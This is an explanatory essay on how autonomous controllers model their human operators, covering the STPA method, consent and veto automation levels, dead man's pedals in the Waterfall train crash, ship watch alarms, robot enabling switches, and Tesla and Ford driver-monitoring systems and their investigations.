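# How an autonomous controller's model of its human operator goes wrong, and how to design it safely

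## What an autonomous controller has to assume about its operator

Many machines and programs now carry out tasks by themselves while a person watches over them. A car steers itself down a motorway with a driver behind the wheel, an autopilot flies an airliner with two pilots in the cockpit, and a software agent edits files for someone who may be at another screen or asleep. In each case, the controller is the automated system that chooses and issues actions, and the operator is the person who supervises it and may have to approve an action, veto it or take over.

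The design of an autonomous controller always includes some assumption or estimate of what the operator is doing. It may come from a measurement, such as a camera's reading of where the driver is looking, or it may only be a sentence in the manual telling the driver to pay attention. Both are part of the operator model, which is everything the controller assumes or estimates about the operator, whether designers fixed it in advance or the software updates it while running. A controller with a wrong operator model can wait for help from someone who has left the room, or act on a permission that nobody gave. The theory that deals best with such errors predates self-driving cars and grew out of the study of accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants.

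### The control loop and the process model

Control engineers describe these systems as loops. The controller takes an action that changes some process in the world, sensors report the new state, and the controller uses this feedback to choose its next action. A thermostat is a simple example. It compares the room's temperature with the setting, switches on the heater if the room is too cold, and switches it off once the readings rise to the setting.

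A thermostat can control a room's temperature because it holds a representation of the room, even if that is only a couple of numbers. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) lists four things a controller needs to control anything: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it, which she calls the process model. Whether the controller is a person or a program, this model has to include how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another.

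Many accidents, she therefore argues, happen when the process model no longer matches the process, so that the controller issues a command that would suit some other situation. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in their handbook on a hazard analysis method, shows that a small omission can cause such a mismatch. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

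A wrong model does its damage through an action, or through the lack of one. Leveson and Thomas call a control action unsafe if, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, it will lead to a hazard. They sort unsafe control actions into four types, which their running example, an automatic brake controller on an airliner, makes concrete:

- The controller does not provide the action, and its absence causes the hazard: no braking during the landing roll.
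- The controller provides the action where the action itself causes the hazard: braking during a normal take-off.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking begins too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The handbook claims that this list is provably complete, although the second type has variants, such as braking by the wrong amount or on one side only. It also requires the context in each entry to be the true state of the world, never the state shown in the controller's model. For example, "brakes during a normal take-off" is an unsafe control action. A model that wrongly shows a landing is one possible cause of it, and the analyst looks for causes afterwards. This rule stops the analyst from settling on one explanation before considering the others.

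Leveson lists four ways a controller's model can go wrong: it may be wrong from the beginning, feedback may be missing or incorrect, the controller may update the model incorrectly, or the design may ignore a time lag. Leveson and Thomas add mundane variants, such as a controller that fills a gap in its feedback with a default value or assumes an earlier command worked when no signal confirms it. A controller can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct sensor reading. During anti-skid braking, for example, wheel-speed sensors may correctly read zero for a moment, and a brake controller that takes this to mean the aircraft has stopped will release the brakes while it is still rolling.

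### The operator as one of the things modelled

Diagrams of a supervised system usually put the human at the top, sending commands down. It is easy to conclude that the controller needs a model only of what lies beneath it. But Leveson and Thomas allow a process model to include beliefs about other controllers, and in their vocabulary a human supervisor is a controller too. ("Belief" is the ordinary term in this literature. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, writes it in brackets beside "process model". For a machine it means a stored value or a built-in assumption that the control algorithm uses, and nothing about a mind.)

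The brake controller already has a small operator model. One of its responsibilities is to brake when the crew asks, so its process model must include whether the crew is asking, and the brake pedal provides that feedback. A pressed pedal is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for a state that no sensor can read directly, in this case the pilot's intention. It is a good proxy, but it would mislead the controller if the pilot's foot slipped.

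A person may also have to carry out the controller's commands. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues advisories that the pilot then has to fly. Leveson therefore describes the pilot as the system's primary actuator, who "may or may not respond", and counts the pilot's delay among the lags that designers have to allow for. An advisory that would work if the pilot reacted at once could be useless several seconds later, so TCAS's advisories have to be based on some assumption about how quickly the pilot will respond.

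Software can wrongly assume what a person will do, just as one pilot did about another in an Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore that Leveson also recounts. During the approach, one pilot disconnected his flight director, an aid that displays steering guidance, and assumed that the copilot would do the same, but the copilot did not. With one flight director still on, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a descent mode that did not hold its airspeed in the recommended way, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

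The operator also has a model of the controller. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's four conditions to AI systems and adds that a human controller should have a model of how the AI behaves. Both models can be wrong at once. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. According to Leveson and Thomas, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

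### The questions an operator model has to answer

In an invented example, an unmanned crane moves loads around a construction yard. Its controller plans the routes and drives the motors. A remote supervisor watches the crane and several other machines through cameras. One route passes over a public walkway, and the supervisor must check the camera and approve each crossing before the crane carries a load over. If no answer comes, the crane holds the load short of the walkway. Holding is its fallback action, the action a controller takes when it gets no usable response.

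"Is the supervisor there?" sounds like one question. For the crane it is at least seven.

- Is anyone present? The chair can be empty while the console stays logged in.
- Is that person attentive? They may be at the desk and absorbed in another machine's camera.
- Are they fit to respond? Someone drowsy or ill can sit upright, face the screen and press a button.
- Can the request reach them? The network, the display and the alarm all have to work, and so does the path back.
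- Do they have the authority? A trainee minding the desk over lunch may have no power to permit a crossing.
- Can they respond in time? The time between the controller's request and the moment when a response would come too late is the response window. A supervisor who needs twenty seconds to check the camera cannot help a crane that must have an answer in ten.
- Have they approved this action? Approval means the operator's actual decision to permit a particular action. Silence does not count, and neither does a reflexive click or a yes to yesterday's load.

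An operator is available if they are present, reachable, attentive and fit enough to respond. An available operator may still lack the authority or enough time, or may have looked at the walkway and decided to refuse.

The answers also go out of date at different speeds. Authority typically changes with the shift, and attention within a second or two. They need different evidence too. A login record is evidence of who is at the desk, but not of whether that person is awake. Designers are tempted to measure whatever is easiest and use that one answer in place of the others. The software then takes a moving mouse to mean that a supervisor is present, presence to mean attention, and eventually attention to mean agreement.

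### Assumptions fixed at design and estimates updated while running

Some of these answers are fixed assumptions, which never change while the system runs. For example, the crane's designers might decide that a qualified supervisor is on duty whenever the yard is open and always answers within thirty seconds. Other answers are running estimates, which the controller revises as signals arrive from the console or from a camera in the office.

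Road vehicles provide a clear example of a fixed operator model. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the numbered levels of driving automation, defines a person's role by what the system's design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on "still has the role of driver". This definition suits a document that assigns duties, but it would be useless as a car's only operator model because it treats an alert driver and a sleeping one the same.

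Some fixed assumptions are unavoidable. No sensor can measure how quickly a pilot will react to an advisory that has not yet appeared, so the designers have to assume a figure, and they can choose a cautious one. But nothing in the running system corrects that figure when circumstances change. Leveson gives the example of implanted pacemakers, whose designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use them in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer held. A change in staffing alone could invalidate the assumption built into the crane's software. If the firm gives each supervisor six machines to watch instead of two, the thirty seconds stay in the software after the reason for them has gone. Leveson advises recording such assumptions where later engineers can find them, which is probably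 right.

A running estimate can show that the supervisor has left, but it still depends on fixed assumptions about which signals count as presence, how long a reading stays valid, and what to do when the signal stops. If the console falls silent, the crane's software may keep the last value of "available", switch to "unavailable", or record the status as unknown. Keeping the last value is the most dangerous option, and it may also be what the software does if nobody planned for this case.

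### Wrong in either direction, and wrong about approval

A controller can overrate its operator or underrate them. For the crane, the two errors look like this.

| Error | What the crane does | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrongly judged available | Sends its request to an empty desk, calls nobody else, and continues to count on a person to notice trouble | A load hangs unwatched while the wind rises. If the rules let the crane proceed when nobody objects, the load passes over people whom nobody has checked for |
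| Supervisor wrongly judged unavailable | Holds the load or hands the decision to a deputy, although the supervisor is watching and ready | Work stops and the load stays in the air longer than necessary. If the crane also ignores the console, a genuine order to stop has no effect. After enough false alarms, staff look for a way to disable the check |

With a given set of signals, designers can reduce one of the two errors only by increasing the other. If the software required a key press every minute before treating the supervisor as available, it would mistake an empty desk for an occupied one less often, but it would more often treat a busy supervisor as absent. Reducing both errors requires better evidence of whether the supervisor is available.

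How far a controller should lean towards one error depends on how safe its fallback action is. In the crane's case the first error looks much worse, because it endangers people under the load, while the second would mostly waste a few minutes. But not every controller should assume the worst about its operator. A car that wrongly concludes that its driver has passed out, and stops in a fast lane, creates a new hazard.

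The third error concerns approval, and it can occur even when the controller is right about the supervisor's availability. The supervisor is at the desk in time, alert and qualified, and has not agreed to the crossing, yet the software records that they have. They may have clicked to dismiss a different alert, approved the previous load, or approved this one twenty minutes earlier, when the walkway was empty. The crane then carries the load over the walkway without permission, which is an unsafe control action of the second type. The reverse also happens: the supervisor approves, the message is lost and the crane waits. The controller needs evidence that ties a particular decision to a particular action. More cameras on the supervisor would not provide it, because posture and gaze don't show which action a person has approved.

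### Consent, veto and the driving levels

How much harm these errors do depends heavily on what the controller does when the operator is silent. The usual vocabulary goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which proposed ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. Two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale matter most here. In action by consent, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. In action unless vetoed, the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the human objects within the time allowed, called the veto window.

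So silence counts as refusal under consent and as approval under veto, whether the supervisor is away, asleep or cut off by a failed network. If the crane works by consent, wrongly treating the supervisor as available mostly causes delay, because the load waits. If it works by veto, the same error leaves the crane moving loads unsupervised, and nothing looks wrong from the yard. A veto arrangement therefore depends on the operator model at every crossing. It also depends on a veto window long enough for a real person to use, and that length can be calculated.

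A supervisor whose six machines each ask for consent many times an hour may start to approve by reflex, which would make the third error the likely one. A veto system interrupts the supervisor less. Consent still seems the better choice for moving a load over a public walkway, where a mistaken wait does much less harm than a mistaken crossing, but it would be hard to justify for moving pallets across an empty yard.

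Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale, on which more automation appears to mean less human control. He treats the two as separate and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. The crane supports his view because its controller plans and drives the entire route, while the supervisor keeps the final say over one stretch of it. The scale is still useful for single actions, where designers can use it to determine what the operator's silence means.

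For cars, SAE International uses a different scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person inside may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over on request. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the 2021 revision labels Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" so that people don't think such cars are automated. The crane supervisor's role is closer to what the revision calls remote assistance, in which a distant person can tell a stuck vehicle where to go without taking over the driving.

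Level 2 and Level 3 cars need different operator models. A Level 3 car depends on a person who is reachable, fit and able to respond within the window. If that person does not respond, SAE International's sequence for Level 3 ends in a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in the lane. A Level 2 car depends on the driver's attention at every moment. It acts at once, with no window for a veto, so the driver has to catch a mistake as it happens.

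People are poorly suited to monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. They have almost nothing to do, so their attention drifts. A driver who looks away for ten seconds and comes to no harm also learns, wrongly, that looking away is safe, and this happens more often as the automation becomes more reliable.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Dobbe quotes two findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The car's control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the crossing truck, and the design allowed the driver to disengage from the driving task for long periods. These flaws made each other worse, because the design relied entirely on the driver in this situation but also let him stop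 paying attention while the automation kept running. One crash doesn't show how often drivers stop paying attention, but it does show that a written instruction to stay engaged is not an adequate operator model. Later fatal crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, showed that pointing a camera at the driver doesn't solve the problem either.

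## The signals used to tell whether an operator is present

Devices that check for an operator, like the camera in those Fords, date back more than a century to handles that stopped an electric train when the driver let go. Each relies on a proxy signal, such as pressure on a pedal or force on a steering wheel, and fails whenever an operator who is asleep, absent or absorbed in a phone produces the same reading as an attentive one.

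### The dead man's pedal at Waterfall

A dead man's control is a handle or pedal that a train driver has to hold in position while the train moves. If the driver lets go, the control cuts the power and applies the brakes. The device measures only force or position, and its designers assume that a conscious person is holding it.

The Tangara, an electric train that entered service in New South Wales in 1988, had two such controls, a foot pedal and a twist grip on the power handle, and holding either one was enough. The pedal had to stay in a central position, and too little or too much pressure triggered the emergency brakes. In principle, the train would therefore stop whether the driver slid off the pedal or collapsed onto it.

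On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train with 47 passengers and two crew left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. It accelerated at full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's investigation report, found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after he left the station. According to the catalogue Research Data Australia, a Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal set after he collapsed.

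This could happen because the pedal needed little force once it was set. Investigators measured the pedals of the wrecked train and five others. Setting a pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg. It then released only when the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, about 4 to 5.5 kg. A driver therefore had to press fairly firmly to set the pedal, but the weight of a resting leg could hold it down. The investigators found no specified minimum for the release force.

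To see whether an unconscious person could hold the pedal down, the investigators put three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight in a simulator and had them pretend to be incapacitated. A person weighing more than 110 kg with both feet well forward held it down by the weight of their legs alone. Someone of the driver's build could do it with one foot and crossed legs, or by wedging a knee under the console or a shoe under the foot heater. The investigators then reproduced some of these results in the rear cab of a moving train. An incapacitated driver could also keep the twist grip in position, though the testers could not reliably repeat this. The train's two data loggers had never been put into use, so the driver's actual posture is inferred from these tests.

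The pedal worked correctly when investigators tested it after the accident, and it would have passed the routine inspection too. Every 90 days, an engineer pressed it until an indicator light came on. This confirmed that a foot could set the pedal, but it didn't test what an unconscious driver's legs would do.

State Rail, the operator, had been warned 14 years earlier, in November 1988, when one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal if he placed his feet at the front of the plate. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Over those 14 years, State Rail accumulated letters, risk assessments and studies of possible additions, but the NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that anyone had improved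 the pedal's safety function. Other safeguards, including the medical procedures for train crew, relied on the assumption that the pedal was infallible. The guard at the other end of the train was supposed to be the second defence, but his training did not cover how to recognise a speeding train.

Some drivers also bypassed the pedal deliberately. Investigators heard that drivers wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal, and found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. In eight of the carriages, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Drivers had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain from using the controls, which could give even an alert driver a reason to prop the pedal down.

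The manufacturer's solicitors argued that nobody can design a dead man's pedal without limitations. That is probably true, because a collapsed driver's foot can press on the pedal as hard as an alert driver's. A higher release force would have caught more collapsed drivers, but it would also have tired healthy drivers and perhaps led more of them to wedge the pedal down with a flag stick.

### Timed buttons for train drivers

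Because an incapacitated driver's leg can still hold a pedal down, railways also use vigilance devices, which require the driver to do something at intervals, such as press a button when a light comes on. The NSW Ministry of Transport describes the typical cycle as a waiting period, a visual warning, an audible warning and finally a penalty brake application. The driver can stop the cycle at any point before the brakes apply by acknowledging it. On modern versions, an ordinary driving action such as moving the power handle also counts as an acknowledgement, and the waiting period depends on the train's speed.

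The Tangaras had no such device. The driver's last action at Waterfall was probably to apply full power, and the train was still accelerating when it reached a signal further down the line about 68 seconds later. Only the modern versions of the device could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study requested by the Special Commission concluded that the device already in use on some of State Rail's intercity trains would have applied the brakes in time to bring the speed below the overturning point.

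The investigators nevertheless did not consider a vigilance device a full replacement for the pedal, or even a wholly reliable backup. On a different stretch of line, a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the device's shortest cycle. An acknowledgement also shows only that the driver could press a button at that moment. The driver may collapse a second later, and at 100 km/h the train would travel about 1.7 km in the next minute.

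Drowsiness is harder to detect than collapse. If a driver goes into cardiac arrest, the button isn't pressed and the brakes come on, but a driver who is falling asleep may well press it, because the movement is small, always the same and very well practised. A prompt every minute adds up to as many as 480 in an eight-hour shift. After a few years, a driver can respond to the light or buzzer while taking in almost nothing of the line ahead, and the device still records the driver as vigilant.

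A shorter interval between prompts would reveal a collapse sooner, but it would also interrupt an alert driver more often and give the driver more practice at pressing without thinking. Counting normal driving actions as acknowledgements reduces the number of prompts, but a drowsy driver can also nudge a handle out of habit. Some designs therefore require a response that the driver cannot give by reflex.

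### Watch alarms on ships' bridges

At night, the officer of the watch may be the only person on a ship's bridge, with the autopilot steering. The officer has no pedal to hold down, and stopping the engines automatically could leave the ship drifting towards a coast or across a traffic lane. The watch alarm therefore alerts other people if the officer fails to respond, and does not control the ship.

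The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, set a performance standard for these alarms in 2002. The master sets a quiet period of between 3 and 12 minutes, and the officer must press a reset button before it runs out or soon after. If nobody does, the alarm goes through these stages:

- A light flashes on the bridge at the end of the quiet period.
- Fifteen seconds later, an audible alarm sounds on the bridge.
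- Fifteen seconds after that, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or a backup officer.
- Ninety seconds after the cabin alarm begins, a further one sounds where other crew members can hear it. Large ships may extend this interval to three minutes, to give the first person time to reach the bridge.

The Tangara pedal could be defeated by holding it down continuously. The standard also guards against this: holding a reset button down must not prolong the quiet period, so wedging or taping it in place does not work.

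If an officer presses the button and immediately falls asleep on a ship with the longest setting, nobody outside the bridge hears an alarm for 12 minutes and 30 seconds. At 12 knots, the ship covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time. With the three-minute setting, it covers 0.7 nautical miles. Although the short setting seems better near a coast, it requires up to 80 presses in a four-hour watch, which brings back the problem of the habitual press. Some ships use motion sensors that reset the alarm whenever somebody moves on the bridge. The officer then doesn't have to press the button, but a sleeper who shifts in the chair may also reset the alarm.

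An alarm also has to be switched on to show whether an operator is present. In March 2013 the cargo ship Danio ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, after the chief officer fell asleep while alone on watch at night. The ship's watch alarm was not in use. A master below deck hears nothing whether the alarm is off or an alert officer is resetting it every few minutes. Silence is therefore evidence of an alert officer only if something else, such as a lock on the mode switch or a logged status, shows that the alarm is on.

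### The three-position switch on industrial robots

A delay of several minutes may be acceptable on the open sea, but it would be too long for a technician who stands within reach of a robot arm while programming its movements. The technician carries a handheld control unit with an enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the right position.

Early enabling switches had two positions, pressed and released, like a simple dead man's handle. The design assumed that a frightened person lets go. People who are startled or in pain often do the opposite and clench, which on a two-position switch keeps the machine running at the worst moment. The modern switch has three positions:

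- Released: the arm cannot move.
- Held halfway, with light and steady pressure: the arm can move.
- Squeezed fully: the arm stops.

When the hand relaxes after a panic grip, it passes back through the halfway position. To keep the arm from restarting at that point, the switch contacts stay open until the technician has released the switch completely and pressed it again. Safety standards generally limit the arm to 250 mm per second in this mode, to give a person some chance of getting clear.

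The Tangara's pedal had the same arrangement, with a central position and a stop on either side. A person's hand opens when it goes limp and closes when they are terrified, so it leaves the halfway position in both cases. But an unconscious driver's limp leg can press on a pedal with much the same force as a relaxed one, so the pedal can stay inside the permitted band. A three-position design only helps if the dangerous states move the control out of the middle position.

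The enabling switch still provides only a contact signal. It indicates that a hand is holding it with moderate force, though a cable tie tightened to the right point could give the same reading. It does not detect where the technician is looking or whether a second person is inside the robot's enclosure. That second person needs their own enabling switch.

### Steering-wheel torque in two Tesla crashes

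A car with partial driving automation can measure the torque, or turning force, that the driver applies to the steering wheel and infer that the driver's hands are on the wheel. The design then treats hands on the wheel as evidence that the driver is paying attention to the road, which is a much weaker inference. Several manufacturers used this measure in the 2010s. The best evidence on it comes from two fatal crashes of Tesla cars running Autopilot.

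In the first crash, the 2016 collision with a crossing truck at Williston, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered data for the whole 41-minute trip. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and in that time the car detected torque from the driver seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about one per cent of the time. The message "Hold Steering Wheel" also appeared seven times, which suggests that the driver touched the wheel mainly to clear the message.

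The design allowed the driver at Williston to continue like this. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without detectable torque on the steering wheel, depending on conditions. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded a chime, then a louder one, showed a final message, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. The weight of the driver's hands was enough to reset the sequence, and there was no limit on the number of resets. The Williston driver always responded before the second chime. The NTSB concluded that torque was "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

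Tesla shortened the intervals in September 2016. Above 45 mph, the first alert came after two minutes if there was no vehicle ahead, or three minutes if the car was following another. Drivers who drew three alerts lost the steering function for an hour or until they restarted the car. These changes probably would not have saved the driver at Williston. His last recorded input, a change to the cruise speed, came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. Even if he had also touched the wheel at that moment, the new software would not have alerted him before the crash. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and a two-minute timer cannot detect whether a driver is looking during that time.

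The second crash happened in March 2018 in Mountain View, California. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the paved triangle before a left-hand exit, accelerated and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. According to the NTSB, he was most likely playing a game on his phone. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel from the moment it began to steer left, 5.9 seconds before the impact. In the last 15 minutes of the drive, his hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, but the car gave no hands-off alert because the software allowed up to three minutes in some conditions.

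The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for 43 per cent of the last minute before the crash, so it did detect torque for about 34 seconds. If the driver was playing the game during that minute, as seems likely, much of the evidence that he was engaged came from a hand on the wheel while he was looking at a screen.

The driver in another Autopilot crash, on Interstate 405 in Los Angeles County, told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he had kept a hand touching the wheel while it rested on his knee, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car*. Torque sensing can also miss an attentive driver. Tesla told the NTSB that a very light touch sometimes fails to register, so an attentive driver with relaxed hands may get an alert on a straight road.

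Some drivers treat the alert as a nuisance, so a few looked for a permanent way to clear it. In 2018 an American company was selling a weight that clipped to the steering wheel and imitated the driver's hands, much as the flag stick imitated the driver's foot on the Tangara's pedal. The regulator ordered the company to stop selling it.

Shortening the delay before a warning helps less than one might expect. By the time the NTSB reported on Mountain View, Tesla had cut the delay again, to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car going 90 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds, and an earlier federal analysis had found that drivers in most crash events had less than three seconds to notice and react. European rules required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds and an audible one after 30, while the United States had no standard. The NTSB called steering torque "an ineffective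 surrogate measure" and recommended that the government develop performance standards for driver monitoring, then require compliant systems in new Level 2 cars.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order such changes, but at first it saw no reason to. In its investigation after Williston, the agency identified no defect in Autopilot's design or performance. It noted that the system required the driver's continual and full attention, and that Tesla had strengthened the hands-on monitoring.

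Its next investigation reached a very different conclusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
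- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA described the car's "weak driver engagement system" as inappropriate for automation that drivers could use so freely. The crash count doesn't account for miles driven, so it can't show how often Autopilot drivers crash compared with others. But the 211 frontal crashes are directly relevant to the operator model, because in each one the car depended on a driver who had time to act but did not act effectively.

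In the third group, the mistake was instead in the driver's model of the car. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving. If the driver did not notice, nobody was steering. The car used the same torque sensor to detect both that the driver was present and that the driver was taking over, and it distinguished the two by how hard the driver turned the wheel.

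In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot and changed their software. The company conceded in its defect report that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update enlarged the alerts on some models and moved them higher on the screen. It increased monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on, and tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. It suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. It also offered a setting in which one pull of a lever started Autopilot and an accidental override switched off the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slowed noticeably.

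In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall's new software was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sent to Tesla the following month, set out the agency's preliminary concerns. Cars with the new software had already been in twenty crashes across all three groups, including nine frontal ones. The agency covered the cabin camera at its test centre and found no difference in when the warnings began with the old and new software. The single-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

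The crash rate may have fallen despite the twenty crashes, so they do not prove that the remedy failed. The letter to Tesla included a request for the mileage needed to find out. The camera test is stronger evidence, but on a narrower point. With the camera covered, the car presumably has to rely on the wheel again, and the recall had not made the wheel signal more informative.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the affected cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure how well the update works. In March 2026 the agency moved a separate investigation, into the system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, to the stage that typically precedes a recall. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*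 (2026).

### Comparing the signals

Cameras measure where the driver is looking, which addresses the main objection to using steering torque. But they can still miss distraction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that in the BlueCruise cars, a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and the system treated looking at a phone held in line with the road as looking at the road.

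Physiological sensors measure the body directly, for example with a heart-rate monitor in a wristband or electrodes that pick up brain activity. They come closest to showing whether a person is fit to respond, but they are awkward to wear, and readings differ a good deal between healthy people. They also do not replace the other signals. A heart monitor might have detected the Waterfall driver's cardiac arrest within seconds, but it would probably have shown nothing wrong with a healthy man playing a game at Mountain View. The choice of signal therefore depends on which failure the designer most needs to detect.

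| Signal | What the equipment measures | What the controller infers | Who gives that reading wrongly | Which available operator it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (pedal, grip or timed button) | Force, position or a press | A conscious person is at the controls | A collapsed driver whose legs hold the pedal; a drowsy one who presses by habit | A driver who shifts a tired foot, or is too busy to notice a prompt |
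| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Hands are on the wheel, so the driver is supervising | A driver with a hand on the wheel and eyes on a phone; a clip-on weight | An attentive driver with a light touch |
| Gaze | Direction of the head or eyes | The driver is watching the road | A driver looking at a phone held in front of the road, or thinking about something else | A driver whose sunglasses hide the eyes, or who is checking a mirror |
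| Physiological | Heart rate, breathing or brain activity | The person is awake and medically fit | A healthy, wide-awake person absorbed in a film | A fit person with unusual readings or a loose sensor |

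## How signals are turned into a judgement of attention

A driver-monitoring camera records the direction of the driver's eyes and head several times a second, and software uses those readings to classify the driver as, for example, "attentive" or "distracted". The software's designers have to decide which directions count as looking at the road, how long a driver may look elsewhere, and how long a look at the road must last before the timer for looking away resets. Two fatal crashes in 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise, show how much these decisions matter. In each case the camera was working, and the software rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

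### Gaze zones and the five-second timer

On certain mapped highways, BlueCruise lets drivers take both hands off the wheel. The car then can't use steering torque to check on the driver, so it depends on a camera on top of the steering column. According to the NTSB's March 2026 report on the two crashes, the software uses the camera's readings to assign the driver's gaze to one of several zones, including the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the front side windows and the footwells. It treats the driver as attentive only when the gaze falls in the windshield zone.

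A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield zone, and the car gives its first alert after five continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, a message appears there, followed by a chime three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and the chime come together. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or, if it cannot detect the lane lines, to a complete stop.

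The timer returns to zero as soon as the camera detects a forward gaze, and a single observation of 0.2 seconds is usually enough. After an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the driver has to look ahead for longer. Resetting at every forward glance means the timer seldom bothers attentive drivers, who check their speed and mirrors all the time. But the software therefore measures only the longest unbroken look away. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone in their lap for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96 per cent of a journey looking at the phone without an alert.

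### The last five seconds in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered to avoid the collision. Traffic was sparse, the road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, which is 12 seconds of travel at that speed. Another driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time.

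The Ford's driver was using the central screen for directions to a charging station. The monitoring module stored his gaze direction five times a second for the last five seconds, so Ford's rule can be applied to where he looked.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time off the road since the recording began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen, 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
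| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. Over five seconds, as the car travelled nearly 550 feet, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances. (One passage in the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to 1.0.) The module's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high.

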